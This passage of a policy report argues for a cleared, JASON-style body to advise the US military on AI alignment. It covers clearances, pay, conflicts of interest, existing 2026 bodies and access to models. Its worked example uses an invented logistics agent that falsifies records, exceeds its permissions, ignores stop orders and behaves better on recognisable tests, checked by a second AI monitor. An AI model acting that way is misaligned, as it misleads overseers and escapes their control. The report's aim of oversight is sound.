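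Financial trouble is the most common reason for denying a clearance. Of 486 contractor denials in 2017, 378 involved financial trouble, 102 personal conduct, 66 drug use and 33 foreign influence, with some cases involving more than one. These proportions are a poor guide to how AI researchers would fare, because they are probably less likely than most applicants to have serious debts and more likely to have family, colleagues or investments abroad.

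The Security Executive Agent, the official in charge of clearance policy, sets one list of criteria for the whole government. *Foreign Influence*, a post on a clearance forum, reproduces some of them, including having a substantial financial interest in a foreign-owned business and living with someone if that relationship creates a heightened risk of foreign pressure. A naturalized American whose parents live in China, or who owns shares in a foreign AI start-up, could raise concerns under these criteria without having done anything wrong.

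Such cases can take years. In Harvey (2026), *ISCR Case No. 25-00962*, an administrative judge refused a clearance in June 2026 over foreign influence alone, 25 months after the applicant submitted the form. In Katauskas (2026), *ISCR Case No. 23-01531*, another judge refused a clearance more than three years after the application, largely because of the applicant's personal and family relationships with citizens of Morocco and Somalia. Both applicants contested the government's objections, so their waits were much longer than average. But a researcher with several job offers might give up long before a hearing.

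### Pay

The pay gap may be smaller than it looks for a few weeks' work. JASON's 2004 rate of $850 a day is worth roughly $1,500 in 2026 prices. Suppose a senior researcher at an AI company earns $1 million a year in salary and shares, or about $4,000 per working day. Six weeks of unpaid leave would cost the researcher $120,000, and the daily fee would recover $45,000 of that. The remaining $75,000 is a lot of money, but perhaps not decisive at that income.

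By taking a full-time government job at $200,000, the same researcher would give up $800,000 a year and might also forfeit shares that the company had promised but not yet handed over. Proposals for permanent government AI centers therefore usually include special pay. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, for example, recommends direct hiring, pay scales for senior specialists and retention bonuses.

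A professor would lose much less income than a company researcher, and might even gain some. Paying company researchers more for the same summer's work could offset their loss, but members who argue as equals may dislike being paid at different rates.

### Shares, computing and confidentiality

Anyone who has worked for an AI company may own shares in it. A member with such shares would have a financial reason to judge that company's model leniently and a competitor's harshly. Selling the shares removes the conflict, but an employee of a private company may be able to sell only when the company allows it.

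Professors can depend on the same companies without owning any shares. Research on large models requires expensive computing, and developers give researchers some of it for free, along with grants and early access to models. A professor who wrote a harsh report might worry about losing this support. The government could reduce this dependence fairly cheaply, at least for testing, by providing computing itself. The Federation of American Scientists' proposal cites an estimate that a cluster for evaluating advanced models would need only 128 to 512 of the best chips, while Meta used 16,000 to train one version of Llama.

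Confidentiality agreements are harder to get around. In 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind signed an open letter saying that such agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns about risk. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that they gave few details, which is what one would expect if the complaint were true but also makes the complaint hard to check. A security clearance does not release anyone from a private contract, so a former employee who knew that a model had failed a certain test could be unable to tell the other advisers, even in a classified room.

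The legal rules on conflicts of interest depend on who hires the adviser. An agency that brings in an outside expert for up to 130 days a year usually makes that person a special government employee. A federal criminal law forbids the expert from working on a particular matter that would affect their finances, unless the agency grants a waiver or an exemption applies. The expert generally has to disclose financial interests too.

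That law does not cover a contractor's consultants, such as Jasons. Federal purchasing rules deal mainly with conflicts of interest involving the contractor itself or contractor staff who help agencies buy things. Whether a consultant must disclose or sell shares therefore depends largely on what the sponsor and the contractor write into their agreements.

A body on JASON's model could thus recruit people with company ties more easily than an appointed board could. But outsiders would have less reason to trust it, particularly if it didn't publish its members' names. Conflicts of interest were less of a concern with nuclear weapons, because physics professors were unlikely to have a financial stake in them.

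### How existing government bodies have fared

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Department of Commerce, tests advanced models for the government. In mid-2025 its budget was about $10 million a year, roughly a tenth of its British counterpart's, according to the Federation of American Scientists' proposal. It had about ten staff by the 2025 count. The proposal praises CAISI's evaluations as rigorous but calls its funding precarious, and recommends expanding it to 80 to 150 technical staff with $67 million to $155 million a year. The enlarged center would cost about a million dollars a year per technical employee, including computing and secure buildings, which would make it a much more expensive way to get advice than JASON.

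The UK AI Security Institute started with £100 million and had about 75 people in 2025, 50 of them technical. It recruited Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to lead its research. Specialists will evidently leave companies for a government that offers them a serious research program, though the institute's London location, close to Google DeepMind, probably helped.

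The Department of Defense has had less success. GAO found that the department's Responsible AI office, which is supposed to help make military AI safe and trustworthy, had filled only three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). The department had 378 AI uses that month, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. The military services do much of the detailed work themselves, but three people could not have examined many of those systems closely.

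The department's council for coordinating this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and GAO found that it still had no charter, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). Officials blamed other priorities. Air Force officials told GAO that during the gap they had trouble learning how other parts of the department handled the same problems. The department accepted GAO's recommendations to define the council's role and address the staff shortage.

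The Responsible AI office may have had willing candidates for its empty posts but no permission to hire them, so the vacancies don't necessarily mean that AI experts do not want to work for the military. On February 28, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred the department from filling any vacant civilian post without his approval. The department eliminated about 78,000 civilian positions that year, a tenth of the total, according to Air Force Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds*.

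Those who do join have reason to worry about how long their jobs will last. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that in May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office that independently checks weapons tests to shrink from 126 authorized civilian posts to 30. Staffing later partly recovered, but GAO warned that the office would struggle to oversee testing if the staffing limits continued. A researcher who had given up company shares to work there would have had little to fall back on if the post was cut.

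### Whether researchers would serve

There is little direct evidence on how willing frontier AI experts are to advise militaries. In 2020 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology surveyed AI professionals in American industry and found that most felt positive or neutral about working on projects funded by the Department of Defense. They were more willing when the project had a humanitarian purpose. The survey did not single out alignment researchers, and opinions may have changed a good deal since.

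People inside government seem to want this advice. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security practitioners, who agreed that the government lacked a dedicated, independent capacity to test AI systems. Most also put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they found acceptable. The survey covered people who would use the advice, but not the researchers who would have to give it.

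Some safety researchers leave AI companies, and some of those who leave look for another way to work on safety. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) reports that at least four senior people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in one week of February 2026. One of them, the Anthropic safety researcher Mrinank Sharma, wrote in his resignation letter that "the world is in peril." Someone who leaves a company over ethics might welcome the chance to warn a government, or might object even more strongly to helping a military.

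The Department of Defense's policy could deter some AI researchers. GAO reports that under the department's January 2026 AI strategy, Responsible AI means using models without usage restrictions that might limit lawful military applications. Researchers who think those restrictions are important might expect the department to ignore their advice. Jasons also learned in 1972 that colleagues could hold them responsible for military work they had no part in, and secrecy made it hard for them to reply.

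My guess is not needed here; a sponsor could find out by asking.

### Possible remedies and what they would cost

Members who serve part-time lose little income, but those who return to a company in September still hold its shares and report to its managers. Part-time service therefore suits professors and nonprofit staff better than company employees.

A sponsor could also clear academics before it needs them. People cannot apply for a clearance on their own, so an agency or contractor would have to choose perhaps 30 specialists and start the process about a year ahead. The group could then respond quickly to an urgent question, because moving a cleared person to a new organization within the Department of Defense took about two days in mid-2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council. However, the government is reluctant to clear people who have no immediate need for classified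 information. The academics would also have to accept continuous monitoring, report some foreign contacts and let officials review certain publications. That is a considerable burden for a professor with students from half a dozen countries, especially if the sponsor never requests a study.

Former AI company staff would know how developers train and test their models. Many senior researchers already have to wait before joining a competitor. FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts, expects "garden leave," a paid period in which departing employees may not work for a rival, to delay such moves by 6 to 12 months. If the company agreed, a researcher could use that time to get a clearance, which takes about eight months. The researcher would still have a conflict of interest unless they sold their shares in the company. Their knowledge would also be a year out of date by the end of the wait,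 which is acceptable for advice on general methods but not for judging a particular new model.

The simplest way to include noncitizens, and people who don't want a clearance, is to let them do the unclassified work. All the briefings for JASON's 2017 study were unclassified, so uncleared specialists could have attended them all. In a similar study of military AI, they could investigate whether a commercial model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested, and cleared members could then check whether the same thing happens in an air force's maintenance system. The uncleared specialists would have to accept the cleared members' account of the result. If only two or three cleared members understood the model well enough to interpret the result, hardly anyone could catch their mistakes.

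## Designs for a cleared advisory body on AI alignment

Congress has told the Department of Defense to prepare for AI more capable than anything in use today, but it gave the job to the department's own officials. The White House has since formed a task force and persuaded leading AI companies to hire auditors. None of these groups can provide the kind of independent advice on military AI that JASON provided on plutonium, though some could supply a new advisory body with evidence.

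### What the government set up in 2026

Section 1535 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), ordered the defense secretary to establish an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it. Most other members are second-ranking officers of the armed services or under secretaries. The committee must write a policy on systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence," forecast where the technology is going, study how adversaries might use it, and consider how a human could override such a system. It must meet at least every three months and report to Congress by January 31, 2027, and it ends in December 2027.

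The public record doesn't show whether the committee has met. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public sign by June 30 that the department had set it up, and none seems to have appeared since. The law doesn't require an announcement, so the lack of one is weak evidence that nothing has happened. Congress gave the committee no staff or budget. Basumallik and colleagues worried that its busy members would delegate the work to subordinates, who might write a report that satisfied Congress and leave the hard disagreements for later. In March, Senator Jim Banks asked for a briefing on the committee, but his main concern in the letter was competition with China (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy*, 2026).

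Section 1533 of the same act created a team under the department's AI chief to write a standard method for assessing AI models. The team has until June 2027 to finish the method and until January 2028 to apply it to the department's major systems. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year, so a powerful model that only a small unit uses could go unassessed. The AI chief's office has also become less transparent. Vincent (2026) reported in November that the office's website now names only two officials, in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*.

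The White House measures began with a voluntary accord on September 29, 2026. The vice president presented it as a sign that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). A task force followed in October, called the Super Intelligence Force after the administration's term for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and Emil Michael, who oversees the Pentagon's merged science board, is a vice chair. Michael is also the Pentagon's chief technology officer (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*), so an official responsible for adopting AI helps lead the group that assesses its risks.

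The task force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, and it aims in part to prevent "overregulation" (Deccan Chronicle, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'*, 2026). At its first meeting, on October 15, it commissioned a report from the president's council of science advisers. The report's subjects include "model control and accountability" (Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026). This is the closest thing so far to an official request for outside advice on alignment, but it concerns AI in general, not the military's own systems.

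On December 3 the task force and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed on deadlines for the accord. Each company will form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by December 31, and set minimum standards for its internal controls by January 31, 2027. The controls are supposed to "monitor the alignment of models" so that the models don't get into computer systems in unexpected ways, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. The promises are voluntary, and Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

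The White House's June memorandum on military and intelligence AI, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), comes closer to JASON in one respect, because it directed officials to start building a "Strategic Reserve" of AI experts from outside government by early October. These experts would help agencies when needed, but the memorandum gives them no right to choose their questions or publish their answers.

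| Group | Who chooses its people | Independent of the Department of Defense? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Steering Committee | Congress named most of the posts; the secretary can add others | No |
| Model assessment team | The department | No |
| White House task force | The administration | Only partly, since a Pentagon official is a vice chair |
| President's science advisers | The president | Yes, but not of the president |
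| Company auditors | The companies they audit | Yes, but not of the companies |
| Reserve of outside experts | Federal officials, by rules not yet public | Unclear, since the defense secretary helps set it up |

A general who wants an outside opinion on a particular AI system therefore still has to ask JASON, a research center or the merged defense board.

### Published proposals

The Federation of American Scientists has proposed enlarging the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing center. The plan deals mainly with staff and equipment. It includes a secure computing site with no connection to outside networks, because some tests require a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and anyone who stole them could run the model. Setting up the enlarged center would cost $155 million to $275 million. Its director would become the president's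 principal adviser on AI risks and could put urgent warnings in the president's daily intelligence briefing. The National Academies would review the center's scientific rigor after three years. A defense secretary couldn't dismiss the center's staff, but the center would still be part of the executive branch.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a more extreme situation, in which the US government takes over the development of artificial general intelligence. A civilian-led board of technical experts would have legal power to stop the training or use of a model. Before each major step, the developers would have to give the board a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe for a particular use). Board members would have the same access to data centers, information and staff as on-site contractors.

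One precedent for that board is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at nuclear weapons plants. The president appoints up to five experts to it, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can belong to the same party. The Department of Energy must give them access and respond to their recommendations, but can reject them. An advisory body on alignment should have the same right to a response. Responding would put little burden on a department, and officials would have to say so if they chose to ignore a report.

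Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, made a narrower suggestion in *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025). It recommended adding tests for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, to the military's existing test programs. Officials would set acceptable failure rates beforehand. Apollo could expect to get some of this work, but setting the rates first is a good idea whoever runs the tests.

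Two former officials, Nguyen and Horowitz, commented on the June memorandum in a Council on Foreign Relations article, *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Both wanted Congress to stay closely involved, and Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, also wanted it to fund independent evaluation.

None of these proposals would create a JASON for AI, meaning a part-time group of cleared scientists who elect their own members. An agency could also order alignment studies from JASON itself, which would be quick and cheap and is probably the best way to start. But JASON has no permanent laboratory for testing models and no guaranteed access to the companies that build them, so a series of studies would soon need more than JASON could provide.

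### Members, money and questions

If members elected their colleagues, as Jasons do, officials couldn't pack the new body. But the founders would have a lot of influence, and alignment researchers disagree about how serious the danger is. A group founded by people who thought the danger was exaggerated might still think so ten years later, whatever had happened in the meantime. Officials who appointed the members could correct this faster, but they could also dismiss anyone who annoyed them.

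The National Academy of Sciences already keeps a list of candidates for the nuclear safety board. It could nominate the first 15 members of an alignment body, deliberately including people who disagree. Those members could then elect the rest to six-year terms. The nominators would need to look beyond famous machine learning researchers. Hastings-Woodhouse cites an informal poll at a leading AI conference in which many researchers didn't recognize the term "artificial general intelligence." The body should also publish its members' names and their financial interests in AI companies, since many plausible members will have some.

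A single sponsor would be simpler to deal with and might share its secrets more readily, but it could close the body if it lost interest. Having several sponsors is safer unless they all pay through one contract, as JASON learned in 2002 and 2019. Two agencies could each hold a contract that any other agency could use. This would be worth the extra paperwork because it would help the body survive a change of under secretary.

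Congress could pay directly for the permanent staff and meetings, and leave sponsors to pay for individual studies. If Congress paid for everything, the body could keep producing reports that nobody wanted. A committee that Congress establishes by statute normally comes under the Federal Advisory Committee Act. To avoid this, Congress could exempt the new body or, as it did for JASON in 2019, tell the department to seek an arrangement with an existing group.

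Members should also be able to choose some of the questions they study, so that an official can't protect a favored system by never ordering a study of it. Officials might treat uninvited advisers as inspectors and tell them as little as possible. Limiting members to two studies of their own choosing a year, with access guaranteed by law, would keep most of the work cooperative.

### Access to models and to the military's systems

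JASON's members could learn how neural networks work from briefings and published papers. To judge whether a particular military agent will behave, advisers would need much more:

- **The model in ordinary use.** Evaluators can give it tasks and see what it does, but they may see only its best behavior.
- **The weights.** With these, evaluators can examine the model's internal workings, or train it further to see whether a hidden behavior emerges.
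- **Training records.** With these, evaluators can avoid relying on tests that the developer has already used in training.
- **The military deployment.** The agent's instructions, permissions and activity logs show what it could do if it misbehaved.

Companies have good reasons to hesitate to grant access. Training records contain trade secrets, and stolen weights could give a rival or a foreign government the whole model. It is also hard to tell how much access the government has already obtained. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government and the leading companies agreed on a voluntary framework for frontier models in August 2026, but that the government kept the text private.

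The government's best leverage over AI companies is as a customer. More than 2 million people used the military's generative AI platform in one week in September (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). The June memorandum already directs agencies to ensure, through contract terms or otherwise, that no company can materially modify a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Contracts could also require companies to give cleared evaluators access.

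But companies can refuse terms. Anthropic would not drop contract limits on using its model for lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and in early 2026 the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other suppliers. Companies would more readily accept access terms that were the same for every supplier and let evaluators work with model weights only on secure government computers.

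The task force has also told AI companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). If the advisory body received those reports, it would learn about failures that had not appeared in tests.

The military may be just as reluctant as the companies to give advisers access. A program office can decide that advisers have no need to know about a certain network. The statement of work should therefore name the systems and records the advisers will see. If the sponsor later withholds any of them, the advisers should say so in their report.

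The advisory body also needs continued access after its first study, because developers release new frontier models several times a year. JASON's 2017 study appeared about six months after its briefings. On that schedule, the military might have replaced a model before receiving the advice on it.

A full-time staff could keep up with new AI model releases, but part-time professors would be freer to speak. The most practical arrangement is probably a small permanent staff that runs tests, with part-time members who choose the methods and interpret the results. Because the members would depend on what the staff showed them, they should repeat a sample of the tests themselves.

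### Publication, dissent and Congress

A law could require an unclassified summary within 60 days of each full report, less than half the time NNSA took with the plutonium summary in 2026. The law on the steering committee requires the department to publish the unclassified part of its report, but sets a deadline only for sending the report to Congress.

An enemy could learn from a summary which systems are unreliable, so some officials will object to releasing one. That danger justifies leaving out details, but not withholding the conclusion indefinitely. The members should write the summary themselves. The sponsor could remove secret facts if it marked each removal.

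The summary should also record disagreements, because alignment is so unsettled that leaving out a serious one would make the advice look more certain than it is. Officials usually want one answer, though, and a published dissent gives a reluctant official an excuse to ignore the majority. Hastings-Woodhouse points to a procedure at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a three-person panel reviews a staff member's technical objection. At some agencies, a stand-in can present the objection so that its author stays anonymous. Anonymity would help a professor whose research depends on a company's goodwill.

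Officials may stop confiding in advisers who go to Congress on their own. Sending reports to Congress automatically avoids much of this problem, because no adviser has to decide whether to bypass an official. Every full report could go to the defense and intelligence committees, along with the sponsor's reply, 30 days after the sponsor received it.

### A worked example

JASON has about 70 members and costs about $9 million a year. At the same cost per member, a 40-member body would cost about $5 million, but a smaller group still needs meetings, clearances and secure rooms, so $7 million is a better estimate. Ten full-time evaluators would add about $10 million, at the same cost per person as in the plan for an enlarged CAISI.

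The $17 million total is about a quarter of the lowest annual budget in that plan. It is based on the body borrowing secure computers, perhaps at the AI test range that the June memorandum calls for. If the body's own site cost as much to set up as the enlarged CAISI, the setup money could instead fund at least nine years of the body's work.

Suppose the Army wants a commercial model to work as a logistics agent on a classified network, ordering spare parts and assigning trucks. The numbers below are invented, but the use is realistic. The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* describes a project that includes AI-driven supply chain management.

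On March 1 the Army asks whether the model is safe. The members can't answer that, so they and the Army spend two weeks agreeing on a narrower question. With the permissions the Army plans to give it, how often will the agent falsify a record, exceed its permissions or ignore an order to stop? The Army must also set the rate it will accept before any testing, and it chooses 1 violation in 1,000 tasks.

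In April the developer provides the weights and a list of the tests it used in training. The Army provides six months of real logistics tasks. The evaluators give the agent 3,000 tasks copied from the Army's records, with nothing to mark them as tests, and 3,000 tasks from a standard test set. The agent breaks the rules six times in the copied tasks and never in the standard ones.

If the agent were equally likely to break the rules in both sets, there would be a 1 in 64 chance of all six violations falling among the copied tasks. The members suspect that the agent recognizes the standard tests and behaves better in them, but the Army's tasks may simply offer more opportunities to cheat. In either case, the results of the standard tests were too favorable.

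Six violations in 3,000 tasks is a rate of 1 in 500, twice the Army's limit of 1 in 1,000, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1 in 250. The Army could add a second AI system that checks each action before it takes effect. If the true rate is 1 in 250, this monitor would have to catch three out of four violations to meet the limit. In trials, it catches nine out of ten violations that the evaluators have planted.

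The members meet for a week in June and report on June 15 that the agent does not meet the Army's limit on its own but probably does with the monitor. They consider the monitored agent suitable for orders that a person can cancel, such as orders for spare parts. They don't think the evidence is good enough for actions where nobody could reverse a mistake in time, such as sending a truckload of blood to the wrong hospital. Four members dissent because planted violations may be easier to catch than the agent's own. The Army's commander decides what to do.

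In July the developer offers a new version. The Army has to approve the change, so the evaluators hear about it in advance and repeat all 6,000 tasks. If the agent and the monitor do as well as before, the advice still applies; otherwise, the members meet again.

The public summary appears by August 14, five and a half months after the request. It gives the question, the Army's limit, the test results, the advice, the dissent and the model version. It leaves out the name of the network, the agent's exact permissions and the kinds of violation the monitor missed. If the Army objects to publishing even the failure rate, the summary could say only that the agent exceeded the limit when it ran without a monitor.

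### Objections

An official could announce that independent scientists had approved the logistics agent and leave out the conditions they had set. Officials have quoted advisers this selectively before, for instance on missile defense. A body with no power to stop a system might then do harm by making it look safer than it was.

Giving the body a veto, as Hastings-Woodhouse proposed for a government AI project, would deal with this directly. But the Constitution requires people who exercise significant federal authority to be officers appointed by the president, a court or the head of a department, so a body that elected its own members couldn't hold a veto. A veto would also make it less clear who was responsible for a military system. The June memorandum leaves that responsibility to commanders and the heads of agencies.

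Publication is the better protection for an advisory body, because officials would find it harder to misquote a report whose conclusion anyone could read. Members should also have a standing right to correct officials who misquote it. These measures wouldn't prevent every misuse, particularly when important conditions on the conclusion were secret.

Officials might also ignore the body. According to *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026), the Department of Defense's January 2026 strategy ranks the risks of moving too slowly above those of "imperfect alignment" and calls for weighing risks "as if we were at war." The strategy also set up a Barrier Removal Board to deal with anything that slows AI down. It describes the adoption of military AI as "a race" (Department of War, 2026). Officials who agree with the strategy could see an advisory body as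 one more barrier.

The department needs some estimate of how misaligned its systems are to know whether it has ranked these risks correctly. The June memorandum also requires military AI to be reliable, steerable and controllable. It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behavior so that the system pursues given objectives, which is close to a definition of alignment. An official who wanted a study could therefore cite a presidential order. In the example, the advice would let the Army start using the agent for spare parts sooner than if commanders had argued about every possible use at once.

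However, if officials value the body mainly because it helps them put systems into service, its members will feel some pressure to keep saying yes. No rule can make an unwilling defense secretary take advice. Basumallik and colleagues thought that sustained interest from even one or a few members of Congress could improve the steering committee's chances of success, and the same is probably true of an advisory body.

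The last objection is that alignment has too little settled science to support official advice. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet make a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's. If the Army asked whether such a model could safely command a brigade, 40 experts might spend a summer on the question and conclude that they couldn't answer it.

The advisers could still tell the Army, before it signs a contract, that a supplier's tests did not support its claims. The greater danger is that an official in a hurry will treat "we don't know" as permission. The sponsor should therefore state in advance what it will do if the evidence is inadequate, such as limiting the agent to actions that people can reverse.
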